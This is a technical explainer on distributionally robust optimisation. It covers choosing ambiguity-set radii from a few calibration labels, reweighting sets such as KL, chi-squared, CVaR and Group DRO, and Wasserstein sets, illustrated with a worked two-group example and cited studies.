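# Calibrating distributionally robust ambiguity sets with a few target labels

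## The problem and the proposed solution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for choosing a model, or making some other decision, when the data's exact probability distribution is unknown. Ordinary training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. DRO instead considers a set of possible distributions, called the ambiguity set, and picks the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

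Early ambiguity sets contained every distribution with the right moments, including many implausible ones. During the 2010s, researchers turned to sets containing every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the training data. A large radius protects against more distributions but produces overly conservative models, while a small one may exclude the distribution the model encounters in use. One proposal is to collect a few labelled examples from the population where the model will be used and choose the radius based on them.

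### Average loss and what it misses

A loss function $\ell(\theta, z)$ scores how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on one example $z$, which consists of features $x$ and a label $y$. The model's risk is its expected loss over a whole population. Nobody has the whole population, so the usual practice, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains it, is to minimise the average over the $n$ training examples and hope that the risk comes down too. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM):

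$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta, z_i).$$

The hope is reasonable if the model will be used on more data of the same kind. But a group that makes up a tenth of the training examples counts for only a tenth of the average, so a model can do badly on that group with little effect on the average.

In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated data with two majority and two minority groups. They tested TabPFN, a pretrained model that predicts from labelled examples in its context, on all four groups in equal numbers. When the majority groups supplied 90% of the labelled examples, accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% on the worst group. A test set with the same mix of groups as the labelled examples would have hidden much of this error, because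 the majority groups would have dominated the score.

A change in the proportions of the groups is a subpopulation shift. If group $k$ has distribution $P_k$ and share $\pi_k$, the population is the mixture $\sum_k \pi_k P_k$, and a pure subpopulation shift changes the shares while every $P_k$ stays as it was. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, give the example of a health risk model whose training data come from academic medical centres, where a minority group makes up 10% of patients, and which then serves a region where the same group makes up 30%. Since nothing changes within the groups, a model's risk is just the weighted sum of its group risks,

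$$R(\theta) = \sum_k \pi_k R_k(\theta),$$

and only the weights move.

Other shifts are easier to describe if we split the joint distribution into $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$. A covariate shift changes only the distribution of features, $P(x)$, while a conditional shift changes how labels depend on features, $P(y \mid x)$. Both can happen at once. Duan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts*, describe an American online retailer that built a model to predict which customers would stop buying. The training data covered people who first bought between January and September 2012. In October 2012 the firm launched a "buy one, get two free" promotion, though its earlier offers had never exceeded 20% off, and it later used the model on customers who arrived after the launch. The new customers' features were distributed differently. Large discounts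 sent by email had also gone from being associated with leaving to being associated with staying, judging by feature attributions from models fitted before and after the promotion. AUROC, a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.729 to 0.676 for a neural network and from 0.736 to 0.686 for a boosted-tree model.

These categories overlap. If a model's inputs don't reveal which group an example belongs to, a change in group shares can by itself alter the relation between features and labels in the pooled data. *Change is Hard* (2023) treats spurious correlations, where a feature goes with a label without causing it, as a kind of subpopulation shift for a similar reason.

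### The minimum of a maximum

DRO replaces the average in ERM with a worst case. Write $\hat P_n$ for the training sample, $D$ for some measure of distance between distributions, and $r$ for the radius. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}_r} \; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta, z)], \qquad \mathcal{U}_r = \{Q : D(Q, \hat P_n) \le r\}.$$

A model's worst-case risk is its highest expected loss over the distributions in the ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}_r$. DRO chooses the model with the lowest worst-case risk. At $r = 0$ the set contains only the empirical distribution of the training sample, so DRO reduces to ERM.

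The choice of $D$ determines what the adversary may do. Some distances only allow it to reweight the training examples, while others allow it to move them. A method can also restrict the kind of shift. For example, *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020) lets the adversary change the features but not how labels depend on them.

In work on clinical prediction, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that if the ambiguity set allows any mix of patient groups, the worst case puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. This may suit a hospital that wants a minimum standard for every group, but a hospital that wants good predictions for next year's patients would be preparing for a year in which they all belong to one group.

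### Three distributions, and an example with two groups

Work on distribution shift usually uses two distributions, a source and a target, but this proposal needs three. The source distribution generated the training data. The calibration distribution generated the few new labelled examples, called the calibration labels. The deployment distribution generates the data the model will receive in use.

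The last two are often different, even though both are "the target". The retailer needs a year to find out whether a customer has left, so in September 2013 the newest customers with known outcomes were those who had joined by September 2012, just before the promotion. Those who joined over the following year had features but no labels. Any calibration sample the firm could have labelled that month would therefore have contained only customers who joined before the promotion. The two can also differ by location, since a pilot hospital that agrees to label 50 records may not be representative of all the hospitals that will buy the model.

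For example, suppose a population has two groups, A and B, and a fixed model has an expected loss of 0.1 on group A and 0.5 on group B. If group B's share of the population is $p$, the average loss is $0.1(1-p) + 0.5p = 0.1 + 0.4p$.

| Distribution | Group B's share | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 0.14 |
| Calibration | 20% | 0.18 |
| Deployment | 50% | 0.30 |

The model and everything within both groups stay the same, but the model's loss more than doubles between source and deployment. The calibration distribution is shifted toward the deployment distribution, but the loss on it shows only a quarter of the eventual rise.

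### The proposal, step by step

Choosing a radius is difficult because the developer seldom knows how large the shift will be. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes many of the choices made in practice as heuristic or even arbitrary. It proposes simulating a shift within the training data by ordering the examples in each group along one dimension, holding out the top or bottom fifth, and choosing the radius that gives minority groups the best accuracy on the held-out examples. This method needs no new labels, but it provides no way to check whether the simulated shift resembles the real one.

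Li, Mao and colleagues note in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible without some information beyond the training sample. They argue that if the developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, the natural radius for the ambiguity set is that size. Calibration labels are a way to estimate it.

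1. Train a model on plentiful source data, with a radius large enough to satisfy a cautious guess.
2. Collect a small number of calibration labels from a target population.
3. Use them to choose a smaller radius.
4. Retrain on the source data with that radius.
5. Deploy the new model, and quote its worst-case risk as an upper bound on its loss in use.

This is a slightly odd use of DRO. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) presents DRO as a method for unknown shifts, in contrast to adaptation methods, which work when target data are available. The proposal keeps the robust objective but also uses some target data, though only enough to set one number.

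Step 3 could mean keeping the radius whose model has the lowest loss on the calibration labels, which is ordinary validation, or keeping the smallest radius whose bound looks trustworthy. The experiments in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) take the second approach, selecting a radius by how often the worst-case risk covers the average loss on fixed batches of data. They recompute the decision at every candidate radius, so the search does not have to assume that a larger radius always does better on this test. If no candidate passes, they keep doubling the largest one. The paper notes that even when a radius passes, a bound that covers the average loss on a finite batch may not cover the population mean, and the ambiguity set may not contain the distribution that produced the batch.

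### Two promises that pull apart

The proposed method is meant to be less conservative, so that the model loses less performance on plausible distributions in guarding against implausible ones. It is also meant to provide a certificate, an upper bound on deployment loss that holds under stated conditions.

The certificate rests on one line of argument, which Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, sets out in general form. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model that DRO chose. If a distribution $Q$ lies in the ambiguity set, then

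$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\hat\theta, z)] \;\le\; \max_{Q' \in \mathcal{U}_r} \mathbb{E}_{Q'}[\ell(\hat\theta, z)],$$

because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. The condition that $Q$ lies in the set is coverage. Guo also shows why a smaller radius is attractive: if it still gives coverage, the certificate is no higher and usually tighter, since the adversary has fewer distributions to choose from. Savings of this kind are not automatic. In Guo's experiments on stock ordering and investment portfolios, calibrated sets could improve reliability but did not always come out smaller or lead to better decisions.

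Shrinking the ambiguity set makes the certificate less conservative, but it also removes distributions from the certificate's protection. Calibration labels can help show that the smaller set covers the calibration distribution, but a buyer wants a certificate that holds in deployment.

In the two-group example, let the ambiguity set contain every mix in which group B's share is within $r$ of its source share of 10%. The model's worst-case risk is then $0.14 + 0.4r$. The smallest radius that covers the calibration distribution is 0.10, which gives a certificate of 0.18. This equals the model's risk on the calibration distribution, but its risk in deployment is 0.30.

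The radius affects the choice of model as well as the bound. Suppose there is a second model whose losses are more even, 0.2 on group A and 0.3 on group B, giving a worst-case risk of $0.21 + 0.1r$. ERM prefers the first model, whose risk is 0.14 against 0.21, and so does DRO at the calibrated radius, where the worst-case risks are 0.18 and 0.22. DRO switches to the second model only when $r$ exceeds about 0.23, which lets group B reach a third of the population. At $r = 0.40$, which is enough to cover deployment, DRO chooses the second model and the certificate is 0.25.

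The better radius depends on the deployment distribution. If deployment had matched the calibration distribution, the wide radius would have raised average loss by 0.04 for unnecessary protection. With group B at 50% in deployment, the narrow radius raises average loss by 0.05, and its certificate is false.

Choosing a large radius does not always solve the problem either. In experiments with classifiers, *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally Robust Learning* (2019) reports that training with a given radius provided little robustness beyond it, but also that a classifier's confidence often dropped sharply at a radius much smaller than the distance to the true distribution. A set large enough to include the true distribution may therefore produce a model with little confidence in any of its predictions.

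### Sampling error and real shift

Much confusion about radii comes from using one symbol for two purposes. A radius can allow for the difference between a finite training sample and the distribution it was drawn from, which exists even if the source and deployment distributions are identical. It can also allow for a real change in the population. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) separate these purposes in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*. A radius meant to prevent overfitting should shrink to zero as the sample grows, because the sample converges to the distribution that generated it. If the radius is meant to protect against an unknown shift, they write, the choice may depend on the decision maker's attitude to risk as well as on the sample size, and is not purely a statistical problem.

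The first purpose has the more developed theory. The statistical guarantees that Kuhn and colleagues review assume $N$ training samples from a distribution and concern how a decision performs on fresh data from the same distribution. The critical rate for the radius in this setting is $N^{-1/2}$, at which DRO acts as a mild regulariser. If the radius shrinks faster, DRO behaves like ERM, and if it shrinks more slowly, the shape of the set dominates the sampling noise. Li and colleagues observe that most existing bounds on how well DRO generalises require a vanishing radius. These bounds therefore address overfitting and reveal little about a shift that more data will not remove.

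A guarantee designed for one purpose can be uninformative for the other. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) discusses an error bound designed for domain adaptation, where the radius stays fixed as the sample grows. If the radius instead shrinks like $1/n$, the bound does not shrink.

In the two-group example, the standard error of group B's observed share with $n$ source examples is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / n}$, or $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.03 for a hundred examples and 0.0003 for a million. With a million examples, a developer who set the radius to two standard errors would quote a certificate of about 0.1402 for the first model. That certificate would describe the source distribution very well, but deployment loss would still be 0.30.

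For a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, as Wasserstein distances do, the radius needed to cover deployment is at most the sum of three gaps:

$$D(\hat P_n, P_{\text{dep}}) \;\le\; D(\hat P_n, P_{\text{src}}) + D(P_{\text{src}}, P_{\text{cal}}) + D(P_{\text{cal}}, P_{\text{dep}}).$$

In the example, these three terms, measured by group B's share, are roughly $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, 0.10 and 0.30. More source data shrinks the first, and calibration labels help estimate the second. The third stays at 0.30 no matter how much of either the developer collects.

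## Sets that reweight the training data

In the two-group example, group B's share measured how far the population had moved. Most datasets have no single number that does this, so DRO needs a distance that works for any two distributions. The f-divergences are a family of distances that measure how unevenly one has to reweight the source distribution to turn it into another.

### Distance as uneven weighting

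Let $P$ be the source distribution and $Q$ some other distribution. The weight $w(z) = \frac{dQ}{dP}(z)$ is the ratio of their probabilities at $z$, so a weight of 2 means that examples like $z$ are twice as common under $Q$. Weights are never negative, and their average over $P$ is always 1. For any convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$, the f-divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(w(z))].$$

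If $Q = P$, every weight is 1 and the divergence is zero. Because $f$ is convex, uneven weights cannot make the divergence negative.

The choice $f(t) = t\log t - t + 1$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which equals $\mathbb{E}_Q[\log w]$, and $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of the weights. Chi-squared penalizes extreme weights much more than KL does. For example, $f(10)$ is 81 for chi-squared and about 14 for KL. Definitions vary, and *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* multiplies chi-squared by ½, which halves every radius.

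Around a training sample, a KL or chi-squared set is therefore just a set of weightings of the training examples.

### Deriving the dual

Fix a model and write $\ell$ for its loss on an example. The adversary's problem is

$$\max_{w \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_P[w\ell] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1, \quad \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)] \le r.$$

With a million training examples, this has a million unknowns. Lagrange multipliers cut them down to two. Attach a multiplier $\eta$ to the first constraint and $\lambda \ge 0$ to the second, and add both to the objective:

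$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell] + \eta\,(1 - \mathbb{E}_P[w]) + \lambda\,(r - \mathbb{E}_P[f(w)]) \;=\; \eta + \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P[\,w(\ell - \eta) - \lambda f(w)\,].$$

For any weights that satisfy the constraints, the added terms are zero or positive. Maximising the right-hand side over all non-negative weights therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. This is easy to do, because the constraints no longer tie the weights together and each example's weight can be chosen separately. The best value for an example with loss $\ell$ is $\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\right)$, where $f^*(s) = \max_{t \ge 0}\{st - f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. Choosing the multipliers that make the bound as tight as possible gives the dual:

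$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0,\; \eta} \left\{ \eta + \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell - \eta}{\lambda}\right)\right] \right\}.$$

Kuhn and colleagues prove that this bound equals the worst-case risk whenever $r > 0$ and $f$ is continuous at 1, as it is for both KL and chi-squared. Training then becomes a single minimisation over $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$ instead of a min-max problem, and it is convex if the loss is convex in $\theta$.

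The derivation also shows where the adversary puts its weight. The best weight for an example is the slope of $f^*$ at $(\ell - \eta)/\lambda$. Since $f^*$ is convex, its slope never falls as the loss rises, so an example with a higher loss never gets less weight than one with a lower loss. For KL, the weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. For chi-squared they are

$$w = \max\left\{0,\; 1 + \frac{\ell - \eta}{2\lambda}\right\},$$

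which rises in a straight line with the loss and drops to zero for examples with low enough losses. A chi-squared adversary can therefore discard the easy examples completely, while a KL adversary always leaves them some weight.

### Mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation

For chi-squared there is a shortcut. Write $w = 1 + u$, so that $u$ averages zero and has variance at most $r$. If $\mu$ is the mean loss and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, both under $P$, then the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

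$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\ell] = \mu + \mathbb{E}_P[u(\ell - \mu)] \;\le\; \mu + \sqrt{r\,\sigma^2}.$$

So the worst-case risk is at most the mean loss plus the square root of the radius times the variance. The adversary reaches this bound with weights $w = 1 + \sqrt{r}\,(\ell - \mu)/\sigma$, provided none of them is negative. The example with the lowest loss gets the smallest weight, so the formula is exact when

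$$\sqrt{r}\,(\mu - \ell_{\min}) \le \sigma,$$

and otherwise it overstates the worst case. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, derive this condition and show that, for bounded losses, the overstatement is at most $r$ times the range of the losses. They also explain why one would use DRO instead of simply adding a variance penalty to the average loss. The penalised loss is generally not convex, even when the loss itself is, while the worst-case risk is.

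In the two-group example, the first model has a mean loss of 0.14, a standard deviation of 0.12 and a lowest loss of 0.1. The formula is therefore exact up to a radius of $r = (0.12/0.04)^2 = 9$. Moving group B's share from 10% to $p$ requires a chi-squared radius of $(p - 0.1)^2/0.09$.

| Group B's share | Chi-squared radius | KL radius | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (source) | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
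| 20% (calibration) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 50% (deployment) | 1.78 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 9 | 2.30 | 0.50 |

The chi-squared radius grows with the square of the shift. Deployment is four times as far from the source as calibration is, measured by group B's share, so it needs sixteen times the radius. Doubling the calibrated radius as a safety margin would cover shifts only up to a group B share of about 24%.

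These figures assume that everyone in a group has the same loss. Suppose instead that the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, with error rates of 10% on group A and 50% on group B. The mean loss is still 0.14, but the standard deviation is now about 0.35. The radius of 0.11 gives a worst-case risk of 0.26 instead of 0.18, and the radius of 1.78 gives 0.60 instead of 0.30. The adversary can reweight individual examples, so it puts extra weight on every misclassified one, including those in group A. The certificate is still valid, but it is much looser. In some classification problems, this kind of reweighting doesn't change which classifier is best.

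### From group size to radius

A developer may find it easier to name the smallest group worth protecting than to name a radius. Suppose a subpopulation $Q$ makes up a fraction $a$ of the source, so that $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some distribution $Q'$ of everyone else. Then $aQ$ can't exceed $P$ anywhere, which means that no weight exceeds $1/a$. This caps both divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\log w] \le \log\frac{1}{a}, \qquad \chi^2(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_Q[w] - 1 \le \frac{1}{a} - 1.$$

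Both are equalities if the subpopulation doesn't overlap with the rest of the source. Group B in the example makes up a tenth of the source, which gives $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ and $10 - 1 = 9$, as in the last row of the table.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use this link to protect groups whose members are unidentified. They were concerned that when a service retrains on its own users' data, a badly served minority leaves, its share of the training data shrinks, and its service gets even worse. In a simulation with two groups, ERM's accuracy on the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds of retraining in most runs, while a chi-squared model trained to protect groups as small as 20% stayed at about 80% accuracy. They also built text autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American and Standard American English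 and had paid workers try them. In dynamics simulated from the workers' answers, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention rate from 0.7 to 0.85, though the majority did slightly worse.

Their radius is $(1/a - 1)^2$, which is larger than necessary for any group below half the population. For a group that makes up one tenth of the population, it is 81, when 9 is enough. The dual formula they minimise then doubles the radius, because they define chi-squared without the factor of ½ but use the constant from the version with it. The bound on the minority's loss still holds, but such errors matter more if a few calibration labels are meant to set the radius precisely.

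Because the radius is linked to group size, a set large enough for one group may also be large enough for others of similar size. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* therefore suggests tuning the radius on a small auxiliary sample from a subpopulation that does worse than average. In simulations, models tuned this way did well even on rare groups far from the sampled one. The paper calls this method a heuristic, and the formal guarantees cover only distributions inside the chosen set.

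### The worst fraction of the population

A KL or chi-squared set that contains every subpopulation of size $a$ also contains a lot else. To get exactly the subpopulations of size at least $a$, let $f$ be zero for weights up to $1/a$ and infinite above that. The worst-case risk over this set is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_a = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\ell - \eta,\, 0)] \right\}.$$

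It is the average loss over the worst-off fraction $a$ of the population. The best $\eta$ is the lowest loss in that fraction, and anyone with a lower loss drops out of the calculation.

In the two-group example, the worst tenth of the source is group B, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}$ is 0.50. The worst fifth is half group B and half group A, and its average loss is 0.30, the same as the loss on the deployment distribution. The worst half has an average loss of 0.18, the same as the loss on the calibration distribution. The calibration distribution doubles group B's share, so no weight exceeds 2, and it counts as a subpopulation that makes up half of the source. The deployment distribution multiplies group B's share by five, so it counts as a subpopulation that makes up one fifth. A set sized from the calibration distribution would protect every subpopulation that makes up at least half of the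 source, but it would not cover the deployment distribution.

The three sets also differ in how much they allow very small groups to grow. Suppose a developer sizes each set to contain every subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of the source. A group that makes up 1% of the source can then grow to at most 10% of the population under the CVaR set, about 31% under the chi-squared set (radius 9), and about 64% under the KL set (radius 2.30). All three sets protect every group of at least a tenth, but the KL set can lead to a far more conservative model if some 1% group has very high losses.

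Lowering $a$ moves the model away from the average and toward the worst-off group. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* analyzes this effect for mean estimation when the data come from several hidden groups. At $a = 1$, the estimate is the overall mean. As $a$ approaches zero, the estimate moves to the point that minimizes the largest distance to any group's mean, regardless of group size. The method doesn't require group labels.

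The choice of divergence remains a matter of judgement, and the same paper describes the general choice of $f$ and radius as an open problem. One simulation in the paper used 100 training examples and a shift that rotated the true boundary between two classes. The divergence that penalised large weights least gave the best model under large rotations, while ERM was best when there was no rotation.

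### Mixtures of named groups

If the training data record who belongs to which group, the developer can restrict the adversary to those groups. Group DRO uses the ambiguity set

$$\mathcal{U} = \left\{ \sum_k q_k P_k \;:\; q_k \ge 0, \; \sum_k q_k = 1 \right\},$$

which contains every mixture of the named groups and nothing else. As with the hospital's patient groups, the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest risk, so Group DRO minimises $\max_k R_k(\theta)$. This is also the quantity that Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to control, but without group labels they could only bound it from above.

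In the example, the first model has a worst-group risk of 0.50 and the second 0.30, so Group DRO chooses the second. Because the adversary can only change the mixture of groups, it can't single out misclassified examples. In the version where each prediction is either right or wrong, the first model's worst-case risk is still 0.50, whereas a chi-squared set with radius 9 would give 1.00.

Basic Group DRO has no radius to calibrate. A developer who thinks a population made up entirely of group B is implausible can add a radius by limiting how far the shares $q_k$ may move from their source values, as the example's original ambiguity set did. Calibration labels would then help estimate the shares.

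Group DRO's set misses shifts that the chosen groups don't describe. Suppose that a tenth of group A has a loss of 1 and the rest has a loss of 0. Group A's average loss is still 0.1, so Group DRO's worst-case risk is still 0.50. But these people make up 9% of the source, and a population made up only of them would have an average loss of 1. A chi-squared set with a radius of about 10.1 would contain that population, but Group DRO's set wouldn't at any setting.

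### Reweighting the features only

The loose bound for right and wrong predictions arises because the adversary chooses its weights after seeing the labels, so it can collect all the examples where the model was unlucky. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* prevents this by letting the weights depend only on the features $x$. The adversary then has to work with the conditional risk $\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x]$, which is the average loss among examples with the same features. The worst-case risk over subpopulations of size at least $a$ becomes

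$$\min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{a}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid x] - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\}.$$

This is the CVaR with the label noise averaged out first, so it is never higher than the ordinary CVaR. If the features in the two-group example reveal an example's group and nothing else about whether the model will be wrong, the conditional risk is 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the group. The worst tenth then has a risk of 0.50, while the ordinary CVaR is 1.00.

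The paper illustrates the difference with a line fitted through the origin. A minority of 15% of the points lies to the left of zero and has noiseless labels, while the majority lies to the right and has very noisy labels. ERM fits the majority, with an average loss of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right. Ordinary DRO mostly selects noisy points on the right, where a better line would barely reduce the loss. The features-only version selects the minority and finds a line that fits both sides about equally well.

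This requires estimating the conditional risk, which is hard because most feature vectors appear only once in the data. If annotators can supply $m$ labels for each of $n$ feature vectors, the error in the worst-case risk shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\min(m, n)}$. Otherwise, the method assumes that the conditional risk changes smoothly with the features, so that similar examples can stand in for repeats. The guaranteed rate of convergence then gets much worse as the number of features grows. In simulations with 50 features, however, the method beat both ERM and ordinary DRO once there were more than about 1,000 examples.

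It also performed well when the assumed group size was wrong. When it was trained for groups of at least 30% but the true minority was 15%, its loss was at most 1.2 times that of a model fitted with knowledge of the groups, across all the test group sizes tried. This is useful if calibration labels give only a rough estimate of $a$, although a simulation with one clean minority is an easy test.

The method doesn't allow for a conditional shift like the one the retailer seems to have faced, so its set would not contain that deployment distribution at any radius. The paper gives the example of predicting reoffending from the type of crime, where unrecorded factors such as income may differ between racial groups and affect the outcome. The paper's extension allows hidden factors to change the conditional risk by up to $\delta$, which someone still has to choose. As $\delta$ grows, the method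 reverts to ordinary DRO.

### Groups missing from the source

All of these sets reweight people whom the source already contains. Suppose that a third group, C, makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the source and 20% of the deployment population, with the rest unchanged in proportion. Covering deployment takes a chi-squared radius of

$$\frac{(0.2 - \varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon(1 - \varepsilon)}.$$

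This is about 3.6 if group C makes up 1% of the source, 40 if it makes up 0.1%, and 400 if it makes up 0.01%. The KL radius grows more slowly, from 0.43 to 0.88 to 1.34, but also without limit. If group C is absent from the source, no finite radius is enough, because no weight can turn a share of zero into 20%. More generally, according to Kuhn and colleagues, if $f(t)$ grows faster than linearly in $t$, any distribution that gives positive probability to something impossible under the source is infinitely far from it.

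No offer in the retailer's training data exceeded 20% off. If discount size is one of the features, no KL or chi-squared set around that data includes customers who received "buy one, get two free". Calibration labels can reveal this problem, since a single example from a missing group makes the estimated divergence infinite, but changing the radius can't fix it.

Even when no group is missing, if features are continuous, almost every new example differs from every training example. A KL or chi-squared set centred on the training sample therefore doesn't contain the source distribution, let alone the deployment distribution. Coverage makes sense only for a set centred on the source distribution itself, whose worst-case risk we estimate from the training sample. For chi-squared, *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* shows that the trained model's excess worst-case risk shrinks at roughly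 the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate. The rate can be slower for divergences that penalize large weights less.

Some f-divergences do allow new examples. Total variation, which uses $f(t) = \frac{1}{2}|t - 1|$, lets the adversary move a fraction $r$ of the probability anywhere. The adversary moves it to the example with the highest loss among those the developer considers possible, so the worst case depends on which examples those are. Discounts of 21% and 70% would be equally new to the retailer's model under this distance, because f-divergences compare probabilities point by point, regardless of how far apart the points are.

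## Sets that move the training data

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart examples are. It is the least work needed to turn the source distribution into another distribution, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If discount were the only feature, moving a tenth of the retailer's customers from 20% off to 21% off would take 0.1 percentage points of work, while moving them from 20% to 70% off would take 5.

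### Distance as the cost of moving

A transport plan $\gamma$ specifies how much probability moves from each point $z'$ to each point $z$. Formally, it is a joint distribution of pairs $(z, z')$ in which $z$ has distribution $Q$ and $z'$ has distribution $P$. If $c(z, z')$ is the cost of moving one unit of probability, the Wasserstein distance is

$$W(Q, P) = \min_\gamma \; \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(z, z')].$$

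An example has features and a label, so the cost has to cover both. For classification, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, use

$$c(z, z') = \|x - x'\| + \kappa \, \mathbb{1}[y \ne y'],$$

where $\kappa$ is the price of changing a label. For numerical labels, the second term becomes $\kappa |y - y'|$. This is the distance of order 1. The distance of order 2 squares each move before averaging and takes the square root afterwards, so long moves count for more.

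### Deriving the dual

Each of the $n$ training examples carries probability $1/n$, and the adversary decides where to send it. Its problem is

$$\max_\gamma \; \mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell(z)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(z, z')] \le r,$$

where $z'$ is a training example and $z$ is its destination. As with the f-divergences, attach a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ to the budget and add it to the objective:

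$$\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell(z)] + \lambda\,(r - \mathbb{E}_\gamma[c(z, z')]) \;=\; \lambda r + \mathbb{E}_\gamma[\ell(z) - \lambda c(z, z')].$$

As before, maximising the right-hand side gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk. The examples no longer compete for a shared budget, because each now pays a price of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. Each can go wherever its loss minus that price is highest. Choosing the $\lambda$ that makes the bound tightest gives the dual:

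$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left\{ \lambda r + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \max_z \big[\ell(z) - \lambda c(z, z_i)\big] \right\}.$$

The bound replaces each training example with the point that has the highest loss after subtracting a penalty for distance from the example. Kuhn and colleagues prove that this bound equals the worst-case risk whenever $r > 0$ and the loss is upper semicontinuous, which allows jumps as long as the loss takes the higher value at the jump.

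In the two-group example, suppose everyone in group A is at one point and everyone in group B is at another, 10 units away, with no other points possible. For the first model, moving someone from A to B raises the loss by 0.4 and incurs a penalty of $10\lambda$. These are equal at $\lambda = 0.04$, and the dual gives a worst-case risk of $0.14 + 0.04r$ for radii up to 9. A radius of 1 gives 0.18, the loss on the calibration distribution, and a radius of 4 gives 0.30, the loss in deployment. The radius grows in proportion to the shift, whereas the chi-squared radius grew with its square.

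### When robustness is regularisation

Suppose that no move can raise the loss by more than $L$ per unit of cost, which makes $L$ a Lipschitz constant of the loss. At $\lambda = L$ no move pays, so every example is its own worst neighbour. The dual then shows that the worst-case risk is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(z_i) + L r.$$

This bound is exact if the adversary can follow the steepest slope indefinitely, because at any lower price an endless move would bring an endless gain. Linear models have this property if the loss is convex with a bounded slope and the features can take any value. For logistic regression with labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and an adversary that can't change them ($\kappa = \infty$), Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that DRO becomes

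$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_i \langle w, x_i\rangle}\right) + r\,\|w\|_*.$$

The dual norm $\|w\|_*$ is the most that $\langle w, x \rangle$ can change when $x$ moves one unit. If the developer measures moves by Euclidean distance, the penalty is the Euclidean length of $w$. If the developer instead measures them by the largest change in any single feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, as in the lasso, a regression method that tends to set many weights to zero. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, use squared distances to prove a similar equivalence for a variant called the square-root lasso.

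So for these linear models, DRO is ordinary regularisation, and the radius is the regularisation weight. Choosing the radius with the lowest loss on the calibration labels is the same as tuning that weight on a small target validation set.

The worst case behind this penalty can be unrealistic. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct distributions that approach it by moving a small part of one training example's weight very far and leaving almost everything else in place. With 1,000 training examples and a radius of 1, a tenth of one example's weight can move 10,000 units. A developer can rule this out by restricting features to possible values, such as the known range of pixel intensities. The simple penalty is then only an upper bound, and finding the exact worst case requires solving a larger optimisation problem. This problem is still convex and tractable for piecewise linear losses,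 but it is intractable in general for logistic regression on a bounded set.

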